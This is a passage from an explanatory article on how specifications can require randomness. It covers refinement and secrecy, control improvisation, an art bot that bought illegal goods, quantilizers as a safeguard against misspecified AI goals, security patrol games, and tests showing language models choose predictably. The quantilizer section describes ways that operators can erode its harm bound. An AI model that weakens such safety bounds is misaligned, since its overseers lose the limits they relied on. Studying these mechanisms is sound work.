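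A verifier could prove the narrower claim that the code follows the correct shuffling method whatever numbers the random generator supplies. The correct method picks one of the three names for first place and then one of the remaining two for second. That gives six sequences of choices, each leading to a different order, so all the orders are equally likely if the generator's numbers are evenly distributed and independent, which the verifier has to assume. A program proved correct in this sense would still have counted as correct on a machine with Debian's faulty generator.

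### Who settles an open choice

Whether an open choice is safe depends on who makes it. Computer scientists call the choice "angelic" if they assume a helper makes it in the designer's favour, and "demonic" if they assume an adversary makes it against the designer. In the secret-bit example, a helper would choose outputs that hide the secret, and an adversary would print it. Refinement normally uses the demonic reading. Alvim explains that a specification counts as correct if every alternative it allows is good, and that an implementation need not keep them all.

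Alvim found that several published definitions of secrecy and anonymity relied on the angelic reading without stating it. In his example, one component of a system passes a secret, either *a* or *b*, to one of three others. The first always prints *a*, the second always prints *b*, and the third prints the secret. An observer may see either letter whichever secret was sent, so the system passes a test that checks only whether both secrets can lead to the same outputs. But the scheduler, which decides which component acts next, could always choose the third, and the output would then reveal the secret.

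The system is secure only if the scheduler's choices protect the secret, which requires the scheduler to have access to it. Alvim considers both assumptions too strong. He divides scheduling between a global scheduler and local ones. The global scheduler chooses which component acts next. It may collude with the attacker, but it cannot see the secrets, so it cannot base its choices on them. Each local scheduler makes the choices inside one component and cannot see anything about the others. Alvim does not reject angelic choice altogether, since a designer may have good reason to rely on a component she controls.

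An adversary's power also depends on when he chooses. In an example from Zilberstein and colleagues, a program tosses a fair coin and an adversary names heads or tails. If he has to choose first, the designer is guaranteed that he matches the coin with probability one half, however he decides. If he chooses after seeing the result, the designer loses that guarantee, because he can match the coin with any probability from 0 to 1.

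Their logic represents what a program may do as a set of probability distributions, so it can describe both kinds of variation in one program. A fair coin toss gives a single distribution, with heads and tails each at probability one half. The adversary's choice gives many distributions, one for every bias he might use. Required variation is the randomness within each distribution, and permitted variation is the choice between distributions. The program is correct only if it meets its specification under every distribution in the set.

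Under some conditions a program can even get required variation from an adversary's choices. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that a program can simulate a fair coin using one whose bias an adversary keeps changing. An old trick of John von Neumann's suggests how this could work. The program tosses the coin twice, uses the first result if the two differ, and otherwise tries again. If heads has probability p on both tosses, heads then tails and tails then heads each have probability p(1 − p). The adversary may change the bias before each pair of tosses, as long as it stays the same between the two tosses and neither side becomes impossible.

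### Making the requirement survive

The most direct repair is to give randomness its own symbol in the specification. The language pGCL, which Cock built into the proof assistant Isabelle, has one operator for open choice and another for probabilistic choice. For any outcome the designer cares about, its rules calculate the lowest probability that the program can guarantee:

open choice between A and B: min(a, b)

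A with probability p, otherwise B: p × a + (1 − p) × b

Here a and b are the probabilities that A and B guarantee. In pGCL, an implementation refines a specification only if, from every starting state, it guarantees every outcome with at least as high a probability as the specification does.

In the secret-bit example, suppose the outcome is that the printed bit differs from the secret. If the choice is open, the guarantee is min(0, 1) = 0. A program that prints the secret also guarantees 0, so it is still a correct refinement. If the specification requires a fair coin, the guarantee is ½, and the program that prints the secret fails. A program that always prints 0 also fails, because its guarantee drops to 0 when the secret is 0. A developer can't make "different" more likely than ½ either, because that would make "same", which is also an outcome, less likely than ½. Cock writes that "probabilistic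 choice cannot be refined away", meaning that the probabilities have to stay as the designer wrote them.

The same program can also contain open choices. Cock shows this with the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show host hides a prize behind one of three doors and a contestant picks one. The host then opens another door that does not hide the prize, and the contestant may switch. Cock leaves the host's choices open and makes the contestant's first pick random. A contestant who always switches wins with probability at least 2/3, however the host chooses where to hide the prize.

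This repair means more work for the designer, who has to state a probability wherever she needs one. The calculations also grow quickly. Cock notes that exact probabilities are impractical to calculate for more complicated programs, so proofs often establish only a lower bound. The proof also has to assume that the generator's seed is good.

Carroll Morgan, one of pGCL's developers, took another approach to secrecy by tracking what the observer doesn't know. The "shadow" of a hidden variable is the set of values it might still have, as far as the observer can tell. Kammüller summarises Morgan's rule as saying that a refinement is secure if it does not shrink the shadow. Suppose a program hides a whole number and its specification is to print any whole number. Alvim, adapting Morgan's example, compares three implementations. If the program always prints 0, the observer learns nothing and the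 shadow still contains every whole number. If it prints 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones, half of the numbers drop out of the shadow. If it prints the hidden number, only that number is left. Under Morgan's rule, only the program that always prints 0 is a secure refinement.

The accepted program keeps the secret, but its output is completely predictable. For the security agent, the designer would have to make tonight's server the hidden variable. The variable's shadow then contains all four servers, and an agent that always inspects server 3 reduces the shadow to that one server. But a shadow contains only the possible values, not their probabilities. The agent that inspects server 1 on 97% of nights also leaves all four servers in the shadow, although an intruder can guess its choice with little risk. Alvim makes a similar criticism of early definitions of secrecy.

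Kammüller applies the idea to public maps of air traffic. If planes visibly fly around a secret location, anyone watching the map can work out where it is. In his secured model, the public map shows a plane on its planned route even when the plane is elsewhere, and a hidden record holds its real position, so the shadow of the secret locations does not shrink. The model needs an additional shadow for each secret part of the system that could affect what the observer sees.

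A specification can also remove the open choices that an observer could see. For the login system, it could require the accounts to appear in ascending order. Jaeger and Hardin consider this impractical as a general method because languages such as B, used in their example, cannot state that a specification leaves nothing open. Even with the order fixed, a malicious developer could make the program wait ten or twenty units of time, depending on the password.

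*Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) builds a restriction of this kind into a method for systems whose parts run at the same time. If a step can lead to two different results from the same state, an observer must not be able to tell them apart. This rules out a program that prints true or false at random. That program is secure, but if it were allowed, a program that prints the secret could count as a refinement of it. The developers of seL4 and CertiKOS, two verified operating-system kernels, made the same trade-off.

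Sun and colleagues used the method on a standard for aircraft operating systems that keeps programs apart except for approved channels. They found that the standard let information leak from recipient to sender, even if it was supposed to flow only the other way. A sender received an error when the recipient's queue was full, so the recipient could signal by emptying the queue or leaving it full. The repaired version drops the message without telling the sender. The proof took four weeks, and only 48 of its 953 lines were the additional security check.

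They conclude from the successful proofs of such systems that the restriction does not significantly hinder practical use. That is plausible for operating systems, because few people want a kernel's visible behaviour to be random. But the security agent needs visible randomness, since an intruder may see which server it inspected and must not be able to guess which it will inspect next. A method that protects secrets by excluding visible random choices therefore cannot describe the behaviour the agent's designer wants.

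### "Pick any" and "pick at random"

Instructions to AI agents can also either allow variation or require it, and everyday language blurs the two. Someone who asks for "a random example" of a French verb usually means that any verb will do, so an agent that always answers with *parler* has done nothing wrong.

Suppose an accountant asks an agent to pick 20 of the month's 500 invoices for checking. If she tells it to pick any 20, it may take the first 20 in the folder, or the 20 shortest because they are quickest to read. If she tells it to pick 20 at random, every possible group of 20 should have the same chance of being picked, which gives each invoice a one in 25 chance. Any list of 20 different invoices would satisfy both instructions, but under the first, an employee who knows that the agent prefers short invoices could make false ones long to avoid a check.

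She can use the demonic reading to decide which instruction she needs. If she would be content for the dishonest employee to make the choice, "pick any" is the right instruction. Otherwise, she should state the probabilities and who must be unable to predict the result.

An agent can lose the requirement to vary when it divides up the work. It might tell a second agent to "choose 20 invoices from this folder". The accountant's instruction permits every list the second agent could return, so the handoff passes the usual test of refinement, even though the new instruction doesn't require the lists to vary. Or the agent might write a short program that draws the invoices with a random generator but sets the seed to 42 so that others can reproduce the result. Each month's list looks mixed, but if the invoices keep the same numbering, the program picks the same 20 positions every month, and an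 employee who has seen one list knows where a false invoice would go unchecked.

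## Building in randomness within fixed limits

In September 2014, the Random Darknet Shopper, a computer program at an art gallery in St. Gallen, Switzerland, bought a set of fire brigade master keys. The program was a work by the artists Carmen Weisskopf and Domagoj Smoljo, who call themselves !Mediengruppe Bitnik. The art historian Jon Lackman explains in *Random Darknet Shopper* that the program blindly selected an item costing less than $100 from an online black market, paid from its own Bitcoin account and had the item shipped to the gallery.

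The program Random Darknet Shopper had $100 a week to spend for three months, according to Sophos' *Police seize robot and its shopping* (2015). Its purchases included counterfeit trainers, a credit card and a scan of a Hungarian passport, according to the ZKM museum's page of the same name. It also bought ten ecstasy tablets. The public prosecutor's office seized the work on 12 January 2015, the day after the exhibition closed. Gorton's *Police release MDMA-buying online art bot without charge* (2015) reports that the prosecutors later ruled that possessing the ecstasy was justified because it had sparked reasonable public debate. They destroyed the tablets, returned everything else and took no further action against the artists.

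It is hard to say whether the program malfunctioned. The ecstasy tablets fitted the budget and arrived at the gallery, so the purchase met every condition in the rule Lackman describes. Weisskopf told an interviewer that the artists hoped for a diverse set of items that would give a good insight into the darknet, and the tablets served that purpose. If the artists had wanted only legal goods, the program would already have failed by buying the counterfeit trainers. But Weisskopf also said it was scary to see what the bot would buy, so the artists would presumably have regretted some purchases. The same markets sold weapons, and buying one would have been an error only under a limit that the rule did not contain.

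The artists could predict that some purchases would be illegal, though not what any particular purchase would be. If one listing in five had been for drugs, for example, the chance of buying none in twelve weekly purchases would have been 0.8<sup>12</sup>, or about 7%. In *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, Asaro (2016) mentions darknet shopping bots that have already bought illegal items. He argues that unpredictability alone need not rule out legal liability, because courts could hold whoever introduced it liable. He finds it harder to assign liability for systems that keep learning after release, because their behaviour depends on data that neither the designer nor the user controls.

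The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), counts software as a product and treats a product as defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after release. According to Latham & Watkins' *New EU Product Liability Directive Comes Into Force* (2024), manufacturers may be liable if such a product unexpectedly develops harmful behaviour. They can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict this defence. That defence would probably not help a maker who had programmed a random choice from a known list. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, so the purchase of the tablets would not have been enough for a claim. Member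 states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market from that date.

### Hard limits, soft limits and odds

The artists could have written their limits into the program. Control improvisation, which Fremont, Donzé and Seshia developed with music in mind, is a way to do this. The designer states what must always hold, what should usually hold and how random the output must be. An algorithm then either builds a program that meets all three demands or reports that no such program exists.

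Earlier music software often used a structure called a factor oracle. It follows a reference melody note by note, but with a small probability it jumps to another point in the melody. A higher probability makes the result stray further from the original. Fremont and colleagues consider this practical, but it gives no formal guarantee about the output. Their own definition has three conditions:

Hard constraint: P(output is in I) = 1

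Soft constraint: P(output is in A) ≥ 1 − ε

Randomness: λ ≤ P(w) ≤ ρ for every output w in I

The set I contains the outputs that obey the hard limits, including a minimum and maximum length. The set A contains the outputs in I that also have some quality the designer usually wants, such as resembling the reference melody. The paper calls the outputs in A "admissible". The soft constraint applies to the program's distribution, so a single output outside A doesn't violate it. If no output has a probability above the upper bound ρ, the distribution has at least log₂(1/ρ) bits of min-entropy.

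For the shopper, the hard constraint might exclude anything that could injure a visitor. The soft constraint might require that at least nine purchases in ten be items the gallery can display, which makes ε equal to 0.1. With ρ set to 1/500, no listing could have more than a 1 in 500 chance of being chosen in any week.

Such demands can conflict. Fremont and colleagues prove that a suitable program exists exactly when the sets contain the right numbers of outputs, written |I| and |A|:

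1/ρ ≤ |I| ≤ 1/λ

(1 − ε)/ρ ≤ |A|

|I| − |A| ≤ ε/λ

The conditions all come from adding up probabilities. If no output may have a probability above ρ, the outputs in I have a total probability of at most ρ|I|, so ρ|I| must be at least 1. Under the same cap, the admissible outputs must have a total probability of at least 1 − ε. The inadmissible ones must each have a probability of at least λ, and their total may not exceed ε. If λ is zero, the conditions that contain it drop out.

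In the paper's example, the task is to produce variations on the string 001. The hard constraint requires three digits, each 0 or 1, with no two 1s in a row. The strings 000, 001, 010, 100 and 101 meet it. Of these, only 000, 001 and 101 are admissible, because they differ from 001 in at most one place.

Suppose the designer wants only admissible strings (ε = 0) and wants each to appear at most a quarter of the time (ρ = 1/4). No program can do this, because the three admissible strings would together account for at most three quarters of the runs. She could raise ρ to 1/3 and let each admissible string appear a third of the time, or she could raise ε to 1/4 and accept an inadmissible string in a quarter of runs. With the second change, a program that chooses evenly among 000, 001, 101 and 100 would be correct.

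That program never produces 010, which is acceptable only if λ is zero. If the designer wants every string to be possible, the program can divide the remaining quarter of its runs between 010 and 100, giving each a probability of 1/8. She cannot set λ above 1/8 without changing ε, because the two strings would then take up more than a quarter of the runs.

### Building the program

The proof of the theorem also shows how to build the program. It tosses a biased coin to decide between the admissible and the inadmissible outputs, and then picks evenly from the chosen group. It picks from the inadmissible group with probability

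ε<sub>opt</sub> = max(1 − ρ|A|, λ(|I| − |A|))

which is the lowest that any program can achieve under the other constraints. In the example, with λ at zero, this is 1 − 3/4 = 1/4.

With longer outputs, the groups can be far too large to list. For example, there are about 9 × 10<sup>20</sup> strings of 100 binary digits with no two 1s in a row. Drawing strings at random and discarding those that break this rule would take about 1.4 billion attempts to find each valid one.

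A program could instead build the string one digit at a time and toss a fair coin whenever the rule allows both digits. This is fast, but it makes some strings more likely than others. With three digits, 010, 100 and 101 would each come up a quarter of the time, and 000 and 001 only an eighth.

To fix this, the program should count the possible endings before choosing each digit. Three of the five strings start with 0 and two start with 1, so it should choose 0 as the first digit with probability 3/5. Repeating this calculation for every digit gives each of the five strings a probability of 1/5.

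Counting is easy when a deterministic finite automaton can check the limits. This is a simple machine that reads the output once, from left to right, with a fixed amount of memory. To check for two 1s in a row, it needs to remember only the previous digit. If such automata can check both the hard and the soft constraint, the time needed to build the program grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The same is true if one of the constraints is instead an unambiguous grammar, a set of rules that can describe a file format and gives each valid file exactly one structure.

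The problem becomes intractable when both constraints are grammars, even unambiguous ones, and also with nondeterministic automata. These automata can accept the same string by several routes, so counting routes gives the wrong number of strings. Fremont and colleagues show that these cases are "#P-hard", meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, which nobody knows how to do efficiently.

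Their proof turns a question about randomness into a question about counting. Suppose every output that obeys the hard limits is admissible, λ and ε are zero, and ρ is 1/N. By the theorem, a program exists exactly when there are at least N admissible outputs. Anyone who could quickly determine whether a program exists for any N could find the exact number of outputs by trying different values of N and narrowing the range. For limits written as logical formulas, the paper therefore offers an approximate method. It uses SAT solvers, programs that search for a way to make a formula true and often find one quickly.

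### When the environment can interfere

A patrol robot cannot choose its whole route in advance if people may close doors along the way. In the reactive version of control improvisation, which Fremont and Seshia introduced in 2018, the program and its environment take turns for a fixed number of moves. The constraints must hold whatever the environment does.

Counting outputs is no longer enough, because the environment can prevent some of them. Fremont and Seshia instead use a quantity called "width", which is roughly the number of different runs the program can keep possible whatever the environment does. They add the widths of the options when it is the program's turn and take the smallest when it is the environment's. Widths then replace |I| and |A| in the conditions for the upper bound ρ.

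Suppose a robot chooses the left or the right corridor, after which staff lock some of the rooms. On the left they may leave two or three rooms open, and on the right one or four. The width is 2 + 1 = 3, so the designer can set ρ as low as 1/3. To meet that limit, the robot should go left with probability 2/3 and then choose evenly among the open rooms. If it chose the corridor with a fair coin and the staff left only one room open on the right, it would end up in that room half the time.

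For limits that deterministic automata can check, the algorithm still takes polynomial time. Fremont and Seshia also consider limits in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "the robot eventually returns to its charger". Planning against an adversary under these limits is harder, but it is just as hard without the randomness requirement.

Treating the environment as an enemy can rule out perfectly good designs. Staff usually lock doors for ordinary reasons, and the designer may know how often they do so. The entropy-based version, by Vazquez-Chanlatte, Junges and colleagues, allows an environment to combine adversarial choices with random events. It measures the program's randomness by causal entropy, which adds up the Shannon entropy of each action given everything that happened before it:

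H = Σ<sub>t</sub> H(action t | everything before action t)

Randomness in the environment does not add to this total. The security agent that chooses among four servers with equal probability scores 2 bits a night, or 14 bits a week, however much the network traffic varies.

However, this measure is an average, so it has the same weakness as Shannon entropy had in the faulty key program. A robot that follows one fixed route half the time could still meet a 10-bit requirement if it chose among enough other routes the rest of the time. An algorithm that looks for the most random behaviour available would be unlikely to produce this robot, but the specification allows it. Limiting the probability of each route to at most 1/1,000 would rule it out.

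### Different routes, same arrival time

An upper bound on the probability of each output doesn't guarantee useful unpredictability, because outputs can differ in ways that don't matter. For example, a robot might choose among 1,000 equally likely routes that all reach the vault at exactly nine o'clock. No route has a probability above 1/1,000, but a burglar can still avoid the robot because he knows when it will reach the vault.

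The earlier version of control improvisation, by Fremont, Donzé and colleagues (2014), had no lower bound λ and no limit on length. If infinitely many melodies were admissible, a program could satisfy any ρ above zero without ever producing an inadmissible one, but it could do so by repeating the same passage a different number of times in each melody. Fremont and colleagues acknowledge this disadvantage for anyone who wants non-repetitive improvisations, and say that a maximum length avoids the problem in music. That limit prevents endless repetition, but it would still allow many melodies that sound almost alike.

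A minimum distance between outputs was considered for both versions. Fremont and colleagues decided against requiring one because they wanted a general method, and not every kind of output has a natural measure of distance. With melodies, for example, someone has to decide whether a wrong note makes a bigger difference than a change of key.

The 2022 version, *Randomized Synthesis for Diversity and Cost Constraints with Control Improvisation*, addresses this by having the designer label each output with the feature that matters, such as the time the robot reaches the vault. She can limit the probability of each label and of the outputs that share it. If no arrival time may have a probability above 1/10, the robot must use at least ten arrival times, so the thousand routes that all arrive at nine no longer meet the requirement. The burglar may still find another pattern the designer did not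 think to label.

This version also replaces the division into admissible and inadmissible outputs with a penalty for each output and a limit on the average penalty. A designer can therefore calculate how much unpredictability adds to the average. Suppose a robot has three routes with different labels, which take 10, 12 and 20 minutes, and the penalty is travel time. If the robot may be predictable, it should always take the 10-minute route. If no label may have a probability above 1/2, the fastest option is to choose between the two shorter routes with equal probability, which adds one minute and brings the average to 11. If the limit is 1/3, the robot has to use all three routes equally, which adds another three minutes and brings the average to 14.

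### What the limits give away

Hard limits can make a system easier to predict. Suppose the security agent's manager requires it to inspect each of the four servers at least once a week. Of the 16,384 possible weekly schedules, 8,400 comply. Even if the agent chooses among these with equal probability, an intruder who has watched for six nights without seeing it inspect server 3 knows that it will inspect that server on the seventh. In 2,160 of the 8,400 schedules, or about one week in four, one server has not yet been inspected by the last night.

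The bound ρ limits how well someone can guess the whole schedule before the week begins, but the intruder can wait and guess one night at a time, using what he has already seen. The manager could turn her rule into a soft constraint with an ε of 10%, so that the agent leaves out at least one server in one week out of ten. In the same situation, the intruder would then be right about server 3 roughly 74% of the time. Dropping the rule would reduce this to 25%, but the agent would leave out at least one server in almost half of all weeks.

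Control improvisation also requires a formal model of the limits. The shopper would have needed a way to decide, from an anonymous seller's description alone, whether an item was dangerous. A program could always obey the rule "buy nothing from the drugs category" and still receive ecstasy that a seller had listed under collectibles. A proof that the program obeyed the rule would be correct, but it would cover only the category in which the item was listed.

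Even when the designer can state a limit formally, checking it may take a lot of computation. To measure how far a melody strays from the original, Fremont and colleagues count the jumps among its last k steps and require the number to stay within a set range. The automaton that checks this roughly doubles in size each time k increases by one, so the method suits only short stretches of music. As with the lottery's shuffle, the proof has to assume a reliable source of randomness.

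### Randomness as a safeguard

Some designers have a reason to use randomness even though they don't need variety and have no observer to mislead. Jessica Taylor proposed one such design in *Quantilizers* (2016) because she was concerned about powerful AI systems whose goals leave out something their operators care about. Her example is a system told to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. If the highest-scoring plan causes a crash, a system that always chooses that plan will cause one every time.

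A quantilizer starts from a base distribution that gives each plan a probability and that the designer considers reasonably safe. This could be the distribution of plans that human traders would come up with. The quantilizer ranks the plans by score and keeps the best fraction q, measured by probability. It then draws one of these at random, in proportion to their original probabilities. With q = 1 it imitates the traders, and as q approaches zero it comes closer to always choosing the highest-scoring plan.

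Keeping only the best fraction q makes each remaining plan 1/q times as likely as before, except that a plan on the boundary may gain less. No plan gains more than that. For any cost that is never negative, it follows that

expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution

The designer does not need to know what the possible harms are, so the bound also covers those that nobody thought to include in the score. Taylor proves that no other method can achieve a higher expected score while guaranteeing the same bound on every possible harm.

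Suppose one in 100,000 of the traders' plans would cause a crash costing $1 billion. The expected cost of imitating the traders is then $10,000 per plan. If q is 1%, the quantilizer's probability of causing a crash is at most one in 1,000, and its expected cost is at most $1 million per plan. It reaches that limit if all the crash plans are in the top 1%. A system that always chose the highest-scoring plan would be certain to cause a crash, at a cost of $1 billion, if that plan were one of the crash plans.

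An engineer can approximate this by drawing 1,000 plans from the base distribution and picking one of the ten best at random. The bound still holds because the ten best plans cannot do more harm in total than all 1,000, so their average harm is at most 100 times the average for the whole sample.

The guarantee depends on the quality of the base distribution. If one in 500 of its plans would cause a crash, the bound at q = 1% allows a crash one time in five. A designer who trains a model to imitate traders also has to trust it on rare plans with high scores, where its training data probably has few examples. And if good plans are rare, the quantilizer needs a small q to find them. Picking out the best one in a million would allow expected harm to rise by a factor of up to a million.

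Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee quickly. If a system makes ten decisions with q = 1/10 each time, a particular sequence of ten can become up to 10<sup>10</sup> times as likely as under the base distribution. The designer could limit the increase to a factor of 10 by having the quantilizer draw once from the best tenth of complete plans, each covering all ten decisions. But these plans may be much worse than a plan made of ten excellent steps.

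The operators can also weaken the protection without changing the code. If they run the draw twenty times and use the plan with the highest score, the bound rises from 1/q to 20/q. Asking for a few more options before choosing may seem sensible to them.

A quantilizer that selects a plan that leads to a crash may be working as designed, since its specification allows a small chance of this. If the designer can recognise some of the dangerous plans, she should exclude them with a hard limit and rely on random selection only for dangers she cannot foresee. Excluding plans makes the remaining ones slightly more likely to be selected. If the excluded plans made up a tenth of the base distribution, the upper bound on any other expected harm rises from 1/q to about 1.1/q times its expected value under that distribution.

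## Unpredictability against an opponent

When a system faces an opponent, its designer can use game theory to work out which random behaviour is correct. She lists each side's possible actions and what every combination is worth to each side, then works out how the system should choose. The answer is often a mixed strategy, a rule that chooses among actions with set probabilities. She can judge the system by how much an opponent could gain from knowing those probabilities.

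The security agent and the intruder play a simple game of this kind, in which an attack fails only if both pick the same server. Suppose the four servers are equally valuable and the intruder has watched for long enough to know the agent's probabilities, though not tonight's choice. He will attack the server that the agent inspects least often, so

intruder's success rate = 1 − smallest inspection probability

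When an agent chooses one of four servers to inspect, the four probabilities add up to 1, so the smallest is at most 1/4. An intruder who knows the probabilities can attack the server least likely to be inspected and succeed at least 75% of the time. The agent can limit him to 75% only by inspecting each server with probability 1/4. If it uses probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, he attacks the last server and succeeds 90% of the time.

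The even choice is the agent's minimax strategy, because it minimises the most that the opponent can achieve. A strategy's exploitability is how much more than this minimum an informed opponent can achieve. The uneven agent has an exploitability of 90 − 75 = 15 percentage points. An agent that always inspects server 3 has an exploitability of 25 percentage points, the maximum.

Min-entropy can give the wrong ranking here because it measures how easily the intruder can guess where the agent will be, while he only needs to find a server where it will not be. An agent that never inspects server 4 and divides its nights evenly among the other three has 1.58 bits of min-entropy out of a possible 2, but the intruder succeeds every time by attacking server 4. If the agent instead inspects server 1 on 40% of nights and each of the others on 20%, it has only 1.32 bits, but the intruder's success rate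 falls to 80%.

### Whose prizes set the mix

If the intruder attacks at random, the agent catches him one night in four even if it inspects the same server every night. The agent has to randomise only because the intruder could learn its habits. In general, how often a player chooses each action depends on what the opponent stands to gain, which can be counterintuitive when one action has a higher payoff than another.

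In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails at the same time. One player, the matcher, wins if the choices agree, and the other wins if they differ. Suppose the matcher wins 4 for a match on heads but 1 for a match on tails, while the other player wins 1 for any mismatch.

Let q be the probability that the other player chooses heads. The matcher expects 4q from choosing heads and 1 − q from choosing tails. If one of these were larger, she would always make that choice, and the other player would respond by always choosing the opposite. They reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone, only if the two are equal:

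4q = 1 − q, so q = 1/5

Now let p be the probability that the matcher chooses heads. The other player expects 1 − p from heads and p from tails:

1 − p = p, so p = 1/2

The matcher should therefore choose heads half the time, although her prize for heads is four times as large. If that prize rises from 4 to 9, she should still choose heads half the time, and the other player should reduce his share of heads from 1/5 to 1/10. If she chose heads on 80% of rounds, he could win 80% of rounds by always choosing tails. With the original prizes, her average winnings per round would then drop from 0.8 to 0.2.

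Unlike this game, the patrol is zero-sum. One side loses whatever the other gains, so the strategy that denies the intruder an advantage also protects the agent. In the pennies game, a matcher who chooses heads half the time denies the other player an advantage, but she averages only 0.5 if he always chooses tails. She could guarantee herself an average of 0.8 by choosing heads one time in five, but he could then win 80% of rounds by always choosing heads. The system's designer has to decide whether the system's own winnings matter more than limiting what an opponent can take.

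### A schedule for an airport

In 2007 the police at Los Angeles International Airport began using ARMOR, a scheduling program from the University of Southern California. It chose when and where to set up checkpoints on the roads into the airport, and which terminals to patrol with dogs. The police wanted to prevent attackers from finding a gap, even after watching them for weeks.

An even spread would have been a mistake, because an attack on a crowded terminal does more harm than an attack on a quiet one. The four servers show how to allow for this. Suppose server 1 is worth 2 to the intruder and the others are worth 1 each. If the agent chooses evenly, he attacks server 1 and gains 2 × 3/4 = 1.5 on average. To minimise his best result, the agent should make every server equally attractive:

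value of server × (1 − probability of inspection) = the same for all four

The solution is to inspect server 1 with probability 4/7 and each of the others with probability 1/7. The intruder then gains 6/7, or about 0.86, on average, whichever server he attacks. A test that required the agent to inspect all servers equally often would wrongly report a fault.

ARMOR used a larger model of the same kind. In this model, the police and the attacker could value outcomes differently, and the police could be uncertain about what type of attacker they faced. The model also assumed that the attacker would study the schedule's probabilities before acting. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a strategy and the other responds. Officers could add requirements, such as a checkpoint at a particular time, but these can make a schedule easier to predict, as the weekly inspection rule does.

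The developers could not evaluate ARMOR by counting attacks, because attacks on airports are rare under any schedule and nobody knows how many attackers a schedule has deterred. Instead, they used the model to compare ARMOR's expected results with those of evenly random schedules, ran experiments in which volunteers played the attacker, and asked the police for their opinion. The comparison is only as good as the values in the model, volunteers may not choose targets as terrorists do, and officers can be satisfied with a schedule that an attacker could predict. Unlike a count of attacks, though, the comparison does test the property the police wanted.

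### A language model on patrol

ARMOR used ordinary code to calculate its probabilities and draw from them. A designer who gives the same job to a language model relies on the model to make the draw. Language models already generate text by drawing each word or word fragment at random from a set of probabilities, so this might seem easy.

Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, tested this with three of Google's Gemini models and the four-server game. They told each model in the prompt that it was a security patrol agent and had to choose one of servers A, B, C and D, each with equal probability, so that an adaptive attacker could not exploit it. They sent this prompt to each model 1,024 times, as separate requests with no record of earlier choices. They then calculated how often an attacker would succeed by always attacking the server that the model had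 inspected least.

The attacker's success rate was 96.6% against Gemini-3 Flash and 99.9% against both Gemini-3.1 Pro and Gemini-3.5 Flash. Gemini-3.1 Pro inspected server C 70% of the time and server B almost 30%, so A and D were practically unguarded. Chance cannot explain rates this high. An agent that picked each server with equal probability would still inspect one slightly less than the others over 1,024 nights, but that would raise the calculated rate only from 75% to between 76% and 77%.

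The attacker in this calculation knows the model's exact frequencies, but he would not need to watch for 1,024 nights to attack. An agent that chose evenly would visit at most two different servers in ten nights only about 0.6% of the time, so after ten nights of nothing but B and C, he could attack A with some confidence.

The prompt gave the models the right probabilities, so the experiment does not show whether they could have worked them out themselves. The models only had to follow those probabilities, and they failed to do so. Gu and colleagues found similar biases outside games in their wider sampling tests.

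Further training may make the problem worse. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) compared base models, trained only to predict text, with aligned models, trained further to be helpful and follow instructions. The models played rock-paper-scissors and a hide-and-seek game against an adversary that could query them and then make the best reply. The base models did better. Querying gives the adversary no advantage against a player who chooses rock, paper or scissors at random with equal probability, because every reply is equally likely to win, lose or draw.

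### Choosing a mix and carrying it out

A model can fail against an opponent by choosing the wrong probabilities or by not following the ones it chose. Silva (2024), in *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games*, found that models could state the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors but did not play it. Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, reported the same gap in an asymmetric version of matching pennies. Neither result shows whether a model would play well if it had a reliable source of random numbers.

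*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tested the two steps separately on six models. Three were commercial (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash) and three had public weights (Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning). In the game, a player called Row chooses Top or Bottom and tries to match Column, who chooses Left or Right. Both players receive a base prize u whatever happens. On top of that, Column earns u for a mismatch, while Row earns u for matching on Bottom and (k − 1) × u for matching on Top.

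Apart from the base prize, this is the pennies game from above, and k = 5 would give the same prizes of 4 and 1. Foster used k = 2, 4 and 8. In every case, Row should choose Top half the time and Column should choose Left with probability 1/k. The prompt described a single decision against "another participant" and did not suggest choosing at random.

When k was 8 and the models could reason before answering, they chose Top as Row in 95% to 99.7% of replies. People make the same mistake. In 2001, the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt found that 96% of their subjects chose Top in a game with the same proportions. An opponent who expects Top can always choose Right and earn 2u instead of the 1.5u he would earn in equilibrium. The models' results varied more when they played as Column. The correct frequency of Left is 25% at k = 4 and 12.5% at k = 8. Haiku came closest, choosing Left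 in 19.4% and 16.7% of replies, while Gemini never chose it at either value.

At k = 2, where Top and Bottom have equal payoffs, Gemma as Row chose the action listed first in the prompt in all 1,440 replies. Foster had varied the order of the actions, so Gemma still chose Top in exactly half of the replies. Someone who counted only Top and Bottom would have concluded that Gemma was mixing, but an opponent who knew the order could have predicted every choice.

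Foster read a sample of the replies at the higher prizes to see how the models chose. All the sampled replies from Gemma and Qwen, and all those from Haiku as Column, worked through the equilibrium and then argued for one action. In one reply, Gemma wrote that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, but chose Top after adding, "But since I have to pick one."

That reply has some merit, because the prompt asked for a single choice, and Top and Bottom earn Row the same on average if the opponent plays his equilibrium mix. But the same model may make this choice for thousands of users. Without a source of random numbers, two copies of a model playing Row from the same prompt made the same choice at least 83% of the time, except for Gemini at k = 4. An opponent can therefore learn how to beat one copy by watching another.

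To test the second step alone, Foster removed the opponent and the prizes and told the models which probabilities to use. For example, he might tell a model to choose J with probability 1/3 and F with probability 2/3. He used nine probabilities from 1/100 to 99/100. When the two letters had unequal probabilities and the models reasoned before answering, Gemma, Qwen, Haiku and Gemini chose the more likely letter every time. Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 replies, and Nemotron in 46 of 3,840.

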